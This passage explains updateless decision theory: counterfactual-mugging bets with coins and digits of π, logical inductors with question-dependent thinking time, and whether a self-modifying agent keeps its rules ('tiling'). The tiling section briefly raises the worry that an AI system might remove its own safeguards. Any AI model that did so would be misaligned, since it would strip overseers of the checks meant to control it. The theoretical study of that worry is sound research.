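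In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) reach the same conclusion with a biased coin. The predictor shows the agent some practice tosses, then asks for $10 if the real toss is heads and pays $100 on tails if the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and always pay. So the agent should use evidence if the predictor takes it as given, and ignore it otherwise.

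This rule is harder to follow for mathematical facts. A Bayesian who has seen a coin land can go back to the probabilities that applied before the toss, but *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that a logical inductor has no comparable starting point. One attempt to supply one used a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that hasn't been shown any theorems. An agent could keep its original probabilities and treat each theorem as an observation. However, *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* concludes that this makes the agent updateless about which theory it is in, but not about the results of calculations. *Doubts about Updatelessness* shows that once a universal inductor has run for long enough and seen enough of the early digits of π, it assigns high probability to the correct later ones. Its traders include so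 many ways of calculating the digits that it can predict them without using the theorems.

The post adds that a predictor who imagines a different digit of π has to decide which of the agent's calculations would also change. Two agents that behave alike in reality could then get different results because they calculate differently, which makes the problem unfair in the sense discussed earlier.

### Putting questions to an earlier self

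Even with a suitable early state, the agent needs to know what it would have believed in that state about situations it hadn't considered. Ordinary logical inductors can't provide these beliefs, because on any given day the market sets prices for only finitely many statements, and each price can depend on all the others. The decision theory UDT1.01 therefore needs an early self whose beliefs work like a program, which the later self can run briefly to answer a new question.

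The early self's thinking time must be limited, because with too much time it would work out the facts it is supposed not to know. One rule is to allow time in proportion to the length of the question. At one second per digit of the position, the early self would get 13 seconds for the trillionth digit of π and 16 for the quadrillionth, which is far too little to calculate either, so the agent would pay in a bet on those digits. In the same bet on whether 206,892,346 is even, the early self would know the answer as soon as it had read the question, so the agent would keep its money. This rule replaces the single cut-off f(n) with one that depends on how hard a question is for its length.

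One can build such a market by sorting statements by length into infinitely many levels, with longer statements at higher levels. A trader at one level may use only current and earlier prices from that level and those below it. The early self can then find any one price by computing only finitely many others. Traders carry their money up from level to level, so they can bet on arbitrarily long statements without overspending.

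One disadvantage is that a trader can no longer correct the price of a short statement by looking at much longer ones, which undermines some of the usual arguments that the prices are sensible. Traders who bet on very long statements also wait a very long time to get their money back, so they can't keep those prices reasonable on most days. The early self's opinions about sufficiently distant questions will be useless, so the agent needs some way to recognise when to stop consulting it.

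### Would the agent keep the procedure?

An agent that can rewrite itself might drop any of these rules once that rule becomes inconvenient. Demski and colleagues worry that an AI system might remove its own safeguards, so they study when an agent would keep its rules. They say that properties "tile" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time.

UDT 1.1 is a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues find an easy proof that such an agent never has a positive reason to rewrite itself if payoffs depend only on behaviour. If the best policy included self-rewriting, some other policy would behave in exactly the same way without it, and the two would be equally good. They don't find this proof very satisfying, because a realistic agent can't plan for everything at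 once and has to trust later decisions that it can't yet predict.

In UDT 1.0 the agent chooses its response to each situation separately, which is more realistic but can leave its choices poorly coordinated. Suppose it gets $10 for pressing a green button on both of two occasions, $5 for pressing a red one both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one. Such an agent would want to rewrite itself. The paper proves that UDT 1.0 has no reason to rewrite itself either, assuming that such failures don't arise and that there are strict limits on what the agent can rewrite. The proof also assumes that the agent values its later choice as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. The authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

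Neither proof covers agents that are still working out the consequences of what they know, which is the case policy selection was designed for. Demski and colleagues write that such an agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, so it is questionable to act on what its early self would have wanted. They would like the agent to use what it learns unless it has a good reason not to. It has such a reason when its choice after one finding would change its payoffs after other findings, or the chances of reaching those findings.

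To apply this test, the agent needs to know what counts as a finding. Observations come in a definite list, but thinking longer only changes many prices a little. The full list of tomorrow's prices could count as the finding, but a statement of that list is far too long to trade on today's market. Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for pricing such long statements, under which each day's change in prices becomes an ordinary Bayesian update on the new list. These rules aren't enough, because a market can satisfy them by assigning probability 1 to its prices never changing. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further conditions would let UDT 1.0 work for agents of this kind and leave them with no reason to rewrite themselves, but they have not proved it.
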